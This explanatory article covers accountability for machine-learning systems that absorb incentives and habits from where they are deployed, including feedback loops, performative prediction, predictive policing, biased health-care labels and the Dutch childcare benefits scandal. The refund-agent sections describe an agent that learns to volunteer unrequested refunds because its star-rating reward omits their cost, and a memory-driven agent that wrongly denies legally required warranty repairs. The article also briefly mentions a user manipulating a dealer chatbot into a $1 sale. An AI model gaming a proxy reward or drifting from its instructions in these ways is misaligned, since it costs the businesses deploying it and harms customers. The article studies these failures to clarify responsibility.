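# Accountability for learned models that absorb incentives and habits from their deployment environment

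## What does it mean for a model to absorb its environment, and who could be asked to answer for it?

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from data, much of which comes from the places where people use them. A program that screens loan applications learns from earlier loan officers' decisions. A chatbot that answers customers may learn from the ratings those customers leave. Either can reproduce a habit or an incentive that nobody wrote into it. Accountability for learned models concerns who must explain the resulting decisions, who deserves blame for them and who has to pay.

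A system's *deployment environment* consists of the users, staff, records, targets, rules and competitors it works among once it is in use. An *absorbed pattern* is a regularity in that environment that a model reproduces even though nobody specified it. Saying that a model "absorbs" a pattern does not imply that it wants or plans to do so.

### Models, training and agents

A model is a computer program that turns an input into an output, such as a prediction, a classification or a paragraph of text. Programmers used to write such programs rule by rule, but most developers now let the program learn from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains this method for general readers. The model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a strength, called its *weight*. During *training*, the model produces an output, and an algorithm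 measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After very many adjustments, the weights encode whatever regularities in the examples helped to reduce the error, including ones the developers never noticed.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model without needing correct answers for it to copy. The model produces an output, a number (the *reward*) records how good the result was, and the algorithm makes high-reward outputs more likely.

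Using a trained model normally doesn't change its weights. The European Union's AI Act also distinguishes training from use. Its definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describe training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and input data as data the system uses to produce an output. The same article defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so the drafters expected some systems to change once in use.

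Developers usually release a model as part of a system with an interface, filters and other software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an *AI agent* as a system that can, with little or no human oversight, plan towards a goal, work through multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and create files, act on the web or delegate to other agents. Many agents also have a *memory*, a store of records from past tasks that the agent consults without any change to the model's weights.

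### A service agent that gives refunds

Suppose a retailer buys a service agent from a software company. The customer service manager decides to score it on satisfaction, measured by the one to five stars customers leave after a chat. The agent's written instructions include the returns policy but do not mention volunteering refunds. Some months later, the agent is offering refunds to people who only wanted to know where their parcel was.

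The retailer is imaginary, but *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly the same mechanism. A service agent accumulates memories in which refunds coincide with good feedback, and it starts to offer refunds without being asked.

The manager never asked for refunds, but created an incentive to give them by leaving their cost out of the score, since people tend to like getting money back. Suppose customers give an average of 4.6 stars to a chat that ends in a refund and 3.9 to one that does not. If the score is simply the number of stars, a refund gains 0.7 whatever it costs the retailer. If the manager had subtracted 0.05 of a star for every pound refunded, a £20 refund would gain 0.7 and lose 1.0, lowering the score by 0.3. Stars are a *proxy measure*, a quantity that is easy to record and stands in for the goal that matters.

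### Four ways in

The agent could acquire the refund habit through four channels, and the channel determines how long the habit lasts and who can remove it.

Records of past decisions are the oldest channel. The software company might have trained the model to imitate the retailer's staff, using two years of chat transcripts from a time when staff had a quota of chats to close and often closed the awkward ones with a refund. The model would learn that habit too. The habit would stay in the weights until someone retrained the model, and even retraining might not remove it, because the newer transcripts would contain the agent's own refunds.

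Live reactions can also change the weights when a developer converts them into reward. *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how Cursor does this with Composer, its model for writing software. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current version, turns them into reward and produces a new version every five hours. A retailer whose agent learned at that pace could test one version in the morning and be running another by the afternoon.

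Agent memory doesn't change the model's weights. The agent saves a note that a customer received a refund and left five stars, retrieves the note when a similar chat begins, and acts on it. The effect lasts as long as the note, and deleting a note is far easier than retraining a model, provided somebody knows which note to delete. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for this problem, includes an agent that remembers full refunds for lost parcels and extends them to customers who signed for the goods. Absorbed habits can harm customers as well as the shop. In another scenario, the agent recalls that cheap gifts carry no warranty and rejects every repair request for a gift, although regulations require equal warranty cover.

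The current prompt is the most temporary channel. A prompt is everything the model receives for one task: the instructions, the customer's messages and any documents the software looks up. If the software adds the week's five best-rated chats as examples, and four of them contain a refund, the model is likely to offer a refund too. Removing the examples stops them from influencing later chats, unless the software has saved the resulting chat to memory or the provider has collected it for training, which makes the influence lasting.

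Shao and colleagues give a compact formula for agents that change through use:

θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Here θᵢ stands for the parts of the agent that can change (its model, memory, tools and workflow) before task *i*, τᵢ is the record of the task, and rᵢ is the feedback on it. The function *f* is the rule for updating the agent. The designers choose *f*, which need not mention refunds at all, but the record depends on which customers turn up and what they ask, and the feedback may depend on how they feel afterwards.

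Memory also does not fit neatly into the AI Act's categories. A stored note is not used to fit a model's parameters, so under the Act's definitions it looks like input data, although it can shape behaviour for months, as training data do. An organisation that keeps careful records of only its training data would miss such notes.

### A test for absorbed patterns

An agent may hand out refunds without having absorbed the habit from its environment. It helps to ask whether the same model, with the same written instructions, would still do so in a different environment.

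To run the comparison, take the agent as it was before it had learned anything from the retailer. Let one copy build up its history in the real environment, *E*, and another copy in an altered environment, *E′*, where, say, ratings do not depend on refunds. Then give both copies the same test conversations and count how often each shows the behaviour *B*:

D = P(B | same start, same instructions, E) − P(B | same start, same instructions, E′)

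If the first copy volunteers a refund in 180 of 1,000 conversations and the second in 4, then *D* is 17.6 percentage points and the environment accounts for nearly all of the habit. Both copies have to be tested on the same conversations, since otherwise the difference might only reflect angrier customers at one shop. The test also needs many runs, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

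Shao and colleagues made a simple version of this comparison. They gave models the same queries with and without a memory of past successes, and found no unsafe responses without the memory.

The choice of *E′* determines what one learns. One can isolate the incentive by changing only the ratings, or the staff's habits by changing only the old transcripts. The work involved also varies a great deal. Emptying a memory and rerunning some chats may take an afternoon, but testing a pattern from the original training data requires training a second model on different data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the first stage of training for a general-purpose model at weeks or months. For such patterns, "the same model" can only mean the same design and training procedure, because the finished weights already contain the pattern.

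Explicit instructions work differently. If the manager had written "offer a refund to anyone who sounds unhappy", both copies would offer those refunds until somebody deleted the sentence. A design fault present at release also survives the change of environment. An agent whose software misreads a 30-day returns window as 300 days will make the same mistake on its first morning at any shop.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to separate because it too disappears when the environment changes, so the comparison has to be combined with evidence about what outsiders did and why. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* recalls a clear case of manipulation, in which a user tricked a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1. A customer who gives five stars because she is pleased with her refund is not manipulating anyone, even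 if her rating trains the agent in the same way a manipulator's would. Customers who have noticed that complaining works, and complain a little more than they otherwise would, are a borderline case.

In the main story of the Jalopnik article, a chatbot at BMW Toronto offered a customer $27,162.79 for his car, when the dealer meant to pay $20,000. According to the sales manager, an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the customer's outstanding loan balance as the dealer's offer. The error came from the chatbot's environment, but it was a single wrong fact rather than a pattern the model could reproduce.

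### The parties

Several people and organisations have a hand in the refund habit, and their power to stop it differs.

| Party | Part in the refund habit | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Provider (the software company) | Built the agent and the rule by which it learns | Training, memory design, limits on refunds |
| Deployer (the retailer) | Put the agent to work and supplied its records | Instructions, permissions, whether to use it at all |
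| The manager | Chose satisfaction as the score | The score |
| Customers who left ratings | Rewarded refunds with stars | Almost nothing |
| Those who bear the cost | None, in most cases | Almost nothing |

The costs may fall on the retailer's owners, or on other shoppers through higher prices and a stricter returns policy.

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. One company can be both. If the retailer had commissioned the agent and launched it under its own brand, it would also fit the definition of a provider. The software company may, in turn, have built the agent on another firm's general-purpose model, as providers of service chatbots often do.

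### Accountability, responsibility and liability

The three words overlap in ordinary speech, and scholars have not agreed on their meanings. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review that found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations alone.

The political scientist Mark Bovens defines *accountability* as the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies his account to machine learning. Bovens calls the judging party the forum, which may be a regulator, a board or a journalist. To describe any such arrangement, one has to state who answers, for what, to whom and under which circumstances.

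*Moral responsibility* concerns who deserves praise or blame. Cooper and colleagues, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, hold that a person is to blame for a harm only if they caused it and were at fault. *Liability* is the legal duty to compensate for harm.

Cooper and colleagues point out that a person who is to blame is nearly always a proper candidate to be held accountable, but that someone can also be a proper candidate without being to blame. An organisation may designate someone to answer because that person has the money, seniority or knowledge to do so. Business managers are used to this. Cranefield and Oren describe a common planning chart in which several people may be "responsible" for an activity, meaning that they do the work, while exactly one is "accountable", meaning that this person makes the final yes-or-no decision.

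In the refund case, liability, accountability and blame can each fall on a different party. Suppose the agent promises a customer £60 back on a coat, against the returns policy, and the retailer refuses to pay. The retailer would probably be liable. Jalopnik reports that in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a refund its chatbot had offered against company policy, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Inside the company, the accountable person may be an operations director who never saw the chats and did not choose the score, but has to explain the losses to the board. The manager is the best candidate for blame if he kept the score despite knowing that refunds raised the ratings. If nobody could have known, there may be nobody to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

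The customers helped cause the habit through their ratings, but it would be odd to blame them for it. Cranefield and Oren repeat an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which a bus passenger leaves a seat empty and the two people who then sit together end up marrying. The passenger may be responsible for the marriage, but nobody would call the passenger to account for it.

Accountability can also work without a finding of liability. BMW Toronto first withdrew its chatbot's offer. When the broadcaster CBC asked about it, the dealer explained the error, honoured the higher price and said only human employees would present such offers from then on. CBC had no power to order a payment, but it could damage the dealer's reputation.

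The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* takes a wider view than Bovens. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, expects those who develop, deploy or operate AI systems to ensure that the systems function properly throughout their life, and to be able to demonstrate this, according to their roles, the context and their ability to act. Ability to act matters a good deal for behaviour learned in use, because paying the customer her £60 settles the retailer's debt but leaves refunds linked to five stars in the agent's memory. Somebody with access to the memory, or authority over the score, has to change that.

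## How does a system come to learn from the effects of its own decisions?

Each time the retailer retrains its refund agent on newer chats, the new version may keep the old one's habit, because those chats include refunds the old version gave, and customers may by then have come to expect them.

A system learns from the effects of its own decisions through a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which its outputs change the data from which it, or its successor, later learns. A loop can form without anyone making a mistake, for example when a lender keeps good records and refits its model on them every year.

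### Where a loop enters

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on automated decisions and sorts feedback loops into five kinds by what the decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, so later training data contain fewer of them |
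| Individual | What people are like | A news recommender shifts its readers' opinions |
| Feature | What the records show about people | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate makes default more likely |
| Model | Which results reach the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who received loans |

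One decision can start several feedback loops at once, and a lending decision can start all five kinds. When people respond strategically, Pagan and colleagues call the loop adversarial. For example, a college applicant who takes extra coaching for an admissions test may become better prepared, which is an individual loop, or may only score higher, which is a feature loop. Better measurement would help with inflated scores, but it can't help where the records are accurate and the people themselves have changed.

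Feedback loops can do harm or good. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a platform began with 496 users from one group and 504 from a second group that was, on average, less interested in the item on offer. Users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers joined each group in proportion to its current size. After 10,000 steps, the second group had shrunk to 89 of the 1,000 users. In another simulation, the platform initially underestimated one group's interests, but the loop corrected the error because each round added accurate information. Engineers call a loop "positive" if it amplifies changes, but those changes need not grow without limit. Pagan and colleagues recommend asking what state the system settles into and whether that state is desirable.

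### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing is the standard example of the model loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents it with an urn of coloured balls. A police department has one officer and two areas, A and B, and wants each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. Each ball stands for a recorded incident, and its colour shows the area. Every day the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to that area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The other area's count doesn't change, because no officer went there.

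Suppose first that the areas have equal crime rates. The long-run split of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution (a family of probability curves between 0 and 1) whose shape depends only on the starting counts. If an urn starts with 6 balls for A and 4 for B, A's long-run share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Starting with 600 and 400 keeps the average at 60% but reduces the standard deviation to about 1.5 points. A department with long records would therefore preserve the old split almost exactly, however it arose, and would never learn that the areas have equal crime rates.

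Now let an officer who visits A find a crime 10% of the time, and one who visits B 11% of the time. If *s* is B's current share of the balls, the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is

0.11*s* / [0.11*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*)]

When *s* is 50%, this chance is 52.4%, which happens to be B's true share of crime. But the new balls raise *s*, which raises the chance in turn, to 62.3% when *s* is 60%. The chance is higher than *s* whenever *s* is below 100%, so *s* can settle only at 100%. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the department ends up sending every patrol to B.

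That happens only in the very long run, especially with rates this close. The smaller pile grows roughly as the larger pile raised to the power 10/11. An urn that started with 100 balls of each colour would still send about 30% of patrols to A after 13 million visits. The simulations by Ensign and colleagues converged much faster. They used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, where the gap between areas was wider, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate software that trains only on recent data. The two areas with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls. The first should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn converged on giving it all of them.

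Residents also report crimes, and their reports arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. Let λ* be A's true share of crime, and let κ be the total weight of reported crime divided by the weighted gap between what officers find in B and in A. A's long-run share of patrols is then

x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ]

For rates of 10% and 11%, and residents who report at the true rates, the formula gives these results:

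| Weight on residents' reports | B's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91.0% |
| 10% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 100% | 52.4% (correct) |

Ensign and colleagues stress that reports reduce the distortion but don't remove it. In this example, though, giving reports a modest weight removes most of it. That result depends on residents reporting at the true rates regardless of where the police are, an assumption that Ensign and colleagues themselves doubt.

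One correction for feedback in predictive policing filters the data that goes into the prediction software without changing the software itself. The more often officers visit an area, the larger the share of incidents discovered there that the department discards. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patrols go to A and 100 to B, and officers find about 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. The department keeps each record from A with a probability of 10%, which is B's share of patrols, and each record from B with a probability of 90%, which is A's share. This leaves about 9 records from A and 9.9 from B, a ratio of 10 to 11, which matches the ratio of crimes found per patrol. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people they were more likely to interview. If the software also uses residents' reports, the department leaves those unfiltered and must give full weight to reports from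 the area it did not visit.

Ensign and colleagues also tested the filter on PredPol, a commercial policing program, in 300 simulated runs of a year each. Without the filter, PredPol's predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the right ratio. With it, they stayed around that ratio but still fluctuated. A drawback of the method is that the department discards most of what it finds. The method also fails if officers overlook some kinds of crime or look harder in some places, because the remaining records are then wrong too.

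### Predictions that change the outcome

In the urn model, patrols affect which crimes enter the records but not crime itself. Many predictions, however, change the outcomes they predict. A navigation app that recommends the fastest road may fill it with cars, and a bank that charges a risky borrower a higher interest rate makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) called such predictions "performative" and developed a mathematical framework for them.

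The central object is the *distribution map*, D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and D(θ) is the pattern of data that appears once people use the model with those numbers. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same for every θ. Retraining means finding the model that best fits the data produced under the previous one:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average error on data from D(θₜ)

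A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data its deployment produces returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data its own deployment would produce.

A lending example shows how the stable and optimal models differ. Suppose one group would repay loans 70% of the time if nobody made predictions about them, and another would repay 30% of the time. Each prediction shifts a group's repayment rate from that baseline by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50%. If the model predicts 70% for the first group, 74% repay. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, which raises repayment to 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%, where prediction and outcome agree. The optimal model predicts 83.3% for this group, and 76.7% repay. Its prediction is too high, but its average squared error is 0.183, compared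 with 0.188 for the stable model, because it pushes the two groups' repayment rates further apart and so makes both groups more predictable.

Retraining does not always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges if

ε < γ/β

where ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model, β measures how sharply the slope of the error responds to a shift in the data, and γ measures how steeply the error curves upwards around its minimum. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds leave less than a thousandth of the original gap. If it is 1 or more, retraining can go on for ever without settling.

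In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call this requirement of weak and smooth influence "patently false in practice". Doctors often treat everyone whose predicted risk exceeds some threshold, so a tiny change in the score can change the treatment and cause a large change in outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues had already given an extreme example, in which an event never happens when the model predicts a probability of 50% or more and always happens when it predicts less. With retraining, the predictions then alternate between 0% and 100%, and no stable model exists.

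Farina and Perdomo's solution is to choose at random among several models. A suitable mixture is always stable, meaning that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. In the extreme case, one could pick at random between predicting 50% and 49.9%. The event then happens half the time, and hardly any fixed prediction would have been more accurate. But this mixture is useless as a forecast because it doesn't distinguish one case from another. The number of deployments their method needs also grows with the number of adjustable parameters, so it suits a scoring formula with twenty inputs far better than a large neural network.

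### Separating a signal from the model's influence

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, takes on the case in which the model's influence is strong. He assumes that the average outcome is the sum of two parts:

average outcome = αf* + βf

The *stable signal*, f*, does not depend on the model, and α is its strength. The current model's prediction is f, and β is now the strength of its influence (Hardt uses the letter differently from Perdomo and colleagues). His example is a video platform. The quality of a video affects how long people watch, but so does the platform's forecast of how long they will watch, because the platform promotes videos with high forecasts. Retraining gives

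fₜ₊₁ = [αf* + βfₜ] / (1 + δ)

where δ is a penalty that the developer may impose on large predictions. Setting fₜ₊₁ equal to fₜ gives the fixed point:

f = αf* / (1 + δ − β)

Each round multiplies the gap to this point by β/(1 + δ), so retraining converges whenever that factor lies between −1 and 1.

With α = 0.5, β = 0.8 and no penalty, successive models starting from zero predict 0.5f*, 0.9f*, 1.22f* and so on, approaching a limit of 2.5f*. At the limit the outcome is also 2.5f*, of which 0.5f* comes from the signal and 2f* from the model. If f* is 4 minutes for some video, the platform predicts 10 minutes and people watch for 10 minutes, but only 2 of those minutes are independent of the prediction.

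Someone who saw only the final model could not work this out. With three consecutive versions, the calculation is easy. The models above moved by 0.4f* and then by 0.32f*, and the ratio of the two steps is 0.8, which is β. In general,

β = (1 + δ) × ⟨fₜ₊₂ − fₜ₊₁, fₜ₊₁ − fₜ⟩ / ‖fₜ₊₁ − fₜ‖²

where the angle brackets multiply the two changes case by case and average the results, and the denominator does the same for the earlier change with itself. Subtracting the model's influence then recovers the signal: 0.9f* − 0.8 × 0.5f* = 0.5f*. The estimate works only while the model is still moving. Once it has settled, both steps are zero and the ratio is meaningless, so an organisation that deletes its early versions may delete the evidence of its own influence.

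The estimate also fails if the world changes between versions. Suppose the signal's contribution rises from 0.5f* to 0.6f* just before the third version, perhaps because people watch more in winter. The third version then predicts 1.32f*, the steps between versions are 0.4f* and 0.42f*, and the calculation gives β = 1.05. An auditor would conclude that the loop was diverging, although the true value of β was still 0.8.

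### Runaway or settling?

Hardt writes that if a click on a platform depends 90% on the display ranking and 10% on the quality of the item, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality. The urn behaves differently because the truth enters its data in a different way. In Hardt's equation, the signal is added to the model's influence, so it arrives afresh every round, whatever the model predicted. In the urn, the crime rate is multiplied by the share of patrols, so an area without patrols contributes nothing. Residents' reports add a signal that doesn't depend on patrols, which is why even a small weight on them had such a large effect.

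Retraining preserves the ranking of the items, but their absolute scores may be far off. When β exceeds 1, the predictions grow without limit unless the developer adds a penalty or rescales them every round. With rescaling, a bound on the remaining error in direction is multiplied by β/(α + β) each round. For the 90–10 platform that factor is 0.9, so the bound takes about 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its size.

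Even the ranking is reliable only if the model influences every item equally. Suppose one video has a signal of 0.5 and a feedback strength of 0.8, while a better one has a signal of 0.6 and a feedback strength of 0.5. Their predictions settle at 2.5 and 1.2, which ranks them in the wrong order. A penalty of δ = 2 would restore the order but push predictions far below the true watch times. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences, but his reassuring main result does not extend to them. He also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, but unpatrolled areas and rejected borrowers do not. A stable signal can also be unfair, for instance if it reflects an old bias in how staff labelled cases.

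Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the basic framework also simplifies by assuming people respond to each model as though it were the first they had encountered. In practice, customers who have spent a year learning what a refund agent rewards draw on that experience when the model changes.

Retraining converges more easily when some of the data don't respond to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies a mixture in which one part of the data responds to the model and the rest changes for other reasons, such as the season or a new law. Suppose a model's influence would multiply errors by 1.5 each round, but 40% of the data always come from outside. Because only the other 60% respond to the model, the factor falls to 0.9 and retraining converges. The stable model then shifts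 whenever the outside data change. Retraining follows it closely if those changes are slow, but lags behind if they are fast.

Whether the developer keeps old data also affects how quickly a model's errors shrink. Hardt considers a language model that learns partly from real text and partly from text written by its predecessor. If real text makes up 10% of each new training set, the gap between the model and the real distribution falls to a tenth of its original size in about 22 rounds. If the developer instead adds real and generated text in the same proportion to one growing pool, the same reduction takes on the order of ten billion rounds.

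### Accurate because it produced the outcome

On the video platform, predicted watch time would match actual watch time perfectly on average, although the platform itself had caused four-fifths of the watching. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that efficient methods can always produce a similar match. No matter how predictions influence outcomes, these methods can make them *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Someone looking at the resulting data might conclude that the model had no influence and was "just a great predictor". Perdomo also shows that such predictions can match the outcomes while explaining none of the differences between people.

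In medicine, the mistake can be fatal. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the wrong patients.

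In a hypothetical example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours and a 70% chance of survival with or without treatment. The other half have a 50% chance with treatment and 30% without it. When the hospital treated everyone, 60% survived. Under the new policy, which leaves the second group untreated, 50% survive. Yet the model's score on the usual measure of how well it separates survivors from non-survivors rises from 0.60 to 0.70 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), because the untreated patients now die more often, as the model predicted.

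A calibration check would at first show a problem, because the model predicted 50% survival for the second group and only 30% survived. The retrained model predicts 30%, the hospital still withholds treatment, and 30% survive. The model is now calibrated and performatively stable, so the check no longer shows a problem, but the patients are no better off.

Conversely, a useful model can look inaccurate because people act on its predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and offers them extra care. If the care works, those patients stay at home and the predictions look wrong. A manager who judged the model by accuracy alone might withdraw it even though it was helping people.

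A borrower or patient who asks for an explanation needs to know what would probably have happened under a different decision. A good accuracy record doesn't provide that information, and the underlying records may not contain it either. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* discusses a rule that denies a form of artificial lung support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the technology later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will not find out, because none of them receive it.

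*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced, much as Ensign and colleagues discard records from heavily patrolled areas. Either remedy requires a record of which cases the model influenced and what staff did as a result. The model's provider seldom has this record. It learns that a patient died or a borrower defaulted, but usually doesn't learn that the hospital had withheld treatment or the bank had raised the interest rate.

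## How do an organisation's routines and policies get into a model?

An organisation's records describe both the people it dealt with and how it dealt with them. A loan file, for example, states the applicant's income and records the decision of a loan officer who followed the bank's policy or the branch's habits. A model trained on such files learns something about the bank's policies and habits as well as about the applicants.

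### Routines and the records they leave

An *organisational routine* is a repeated, recognisable way an organisation gets something done, such as hiring a clerk or setting a price. *What Is Routine Dynamics?* (Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea back to early research on factory efficiency. In 1958 the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon described a routine as a fixed response to a defined stimulus. People learn it over time, and it saves them from searching for an answer and weighing the options.

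In 1982, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared routines to genes, because a firm's routines help determine whether it survives in the market. They also described routines as a firm's memory, since a firm retains much of its knowledge by continuing to use it, and as truces between people whose interests differ. At the retailer with the refund agent, for example, the finance department may want fewer refunds and the service staff fewer arguments, and the two may have agreed to refund anything under £30 without questions. A model trained on the shop's chats could learn the £30 limit, but it would learn nothing about the disagreement behind it and would keep applying the limit after the finance department had asked to renegotiate it.

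Later researchers in the field of routine dynamics watched what people do when they carry out a routine. Feldman and colleagues report that these studies found more variety than earlier theory had allowed for, and that routines could be a source of change. Training data captures a routine only as it stood when staff made the records. A clerk who notices that a rule has become pointless can start bending it the next day, but a trained model keeps applying the rule until somebody retrains or overrides it.

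### From an approval to a label

To train a model on past cases, a developer usually needs a correct answer, or *label*, for each one. Organisations often have no record of the correct answers but plenty of records of what their staff decided, so developers use those decisions as the labels. A model trained on approvals therefore learns whom the staff approved, which is not the same as who deserved approval.

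A bank might receive 1,000 loan applications from a town and 1,000 from the surrounding villages, with 700 people in each group who would repay. The bank requires an interview at its branch in the town, and many villagers cannot get there. Staff approve 600 applicants from the town and 400 from the villages. A model trained on these decisions will give villagers lower scores if it receives their postcodes, even if it has no data about the interviews. If the bank later drops the interview, the model will still give villagers lower scores.

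Testing the model on files kept back from training would not reveal the problem, because the same policy shaped those files. A model that matched every past decision would score perfectly while rejecting at least 300 villagers who would have repaid, compared with at least 100 townspeople. Repayment would be a better label, but there is no repayment data for rejected applicants.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

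Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

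The software used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the next year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015.

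At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Yet the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Both findings can be true because Black patients cost about $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this, including poor transport, competing demands from work, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

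This gap arose because the manufacturer chose cost, which insurers record reliably, as a proxy for medical need, not because anyone wrote it into the software. The model therefore reproduced the health system's unequal spending, and the more accurately it predicted cost, the more closely it did so. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that closing the gap in health at equal scores would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

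To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
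| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A developer could have defended any of these labels. Choosing illness instead of total cost as the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made cost predictions less accurate.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data, which covered about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some of that improvement follows from the design, because the new label included health and the test counted illnesses. A count of diagnosed illnesses can also miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor, so the new label may still have part of the old label's problem.

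### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority introduced its "risk classification model" for benefit applications in 2013. The model estimated how likely an application was to be inaccurate, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores, according to the AI Incident Database. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as self-learning, meaning it could change with experience without programmers specifying the changes.

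The tax authority's algorithm learned to treat low income as a warning sign. NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021) reports that the algorithm itself determined which signals pointed to error or fraud. The authority acknowledged that, from March 2016 at the latest, low incomes had raised the risk score and high incomes had lowered it. Poorer parents may have made more mistakes on the forms, or officials may have checked them more often and so found more. A record that an application contained an error doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show whether the parent intended fraud, and the authority treated parents as fraudsters over a missing signature or a late payment.

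Nationality entered the model differently, because somebody chose to include it. "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" was one of the inputs, and applicants without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores, which Amnesty International calls racial profiling. The choice of input was a policy. Only the weight the model learned for it could count as an absorbed pattern, so attributing the whole result to the algorithm's learning would excuse a human decision.

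The authority had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its own costs. Amnesty International points out that this rewarded the authority for taking money even when the accusations were wrong. This incentive affected how officials handled the flagged claims, whether or not it also reached the model through their decisions.

The authority investigated the parents whom the model had selected and suspended their benefits. Officials could not see what had produced a score, and parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Families had to repay large sums at once, and some lost their jobs or homes. According to the AI Incident Database, more than 20,000 parents were wrongly labelled as fraudsters. Amnesty International blames harsh recovery rules, rigid readings of the law and a failure to act on warnings, as well as the model.

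The Dutch government resigned on 15 January 2021, and that month the cabinet announced a fixed compensation payment for each victim. Amnesty International objected that the scheme ignored individual circumstances and offered no redress for discrimination.

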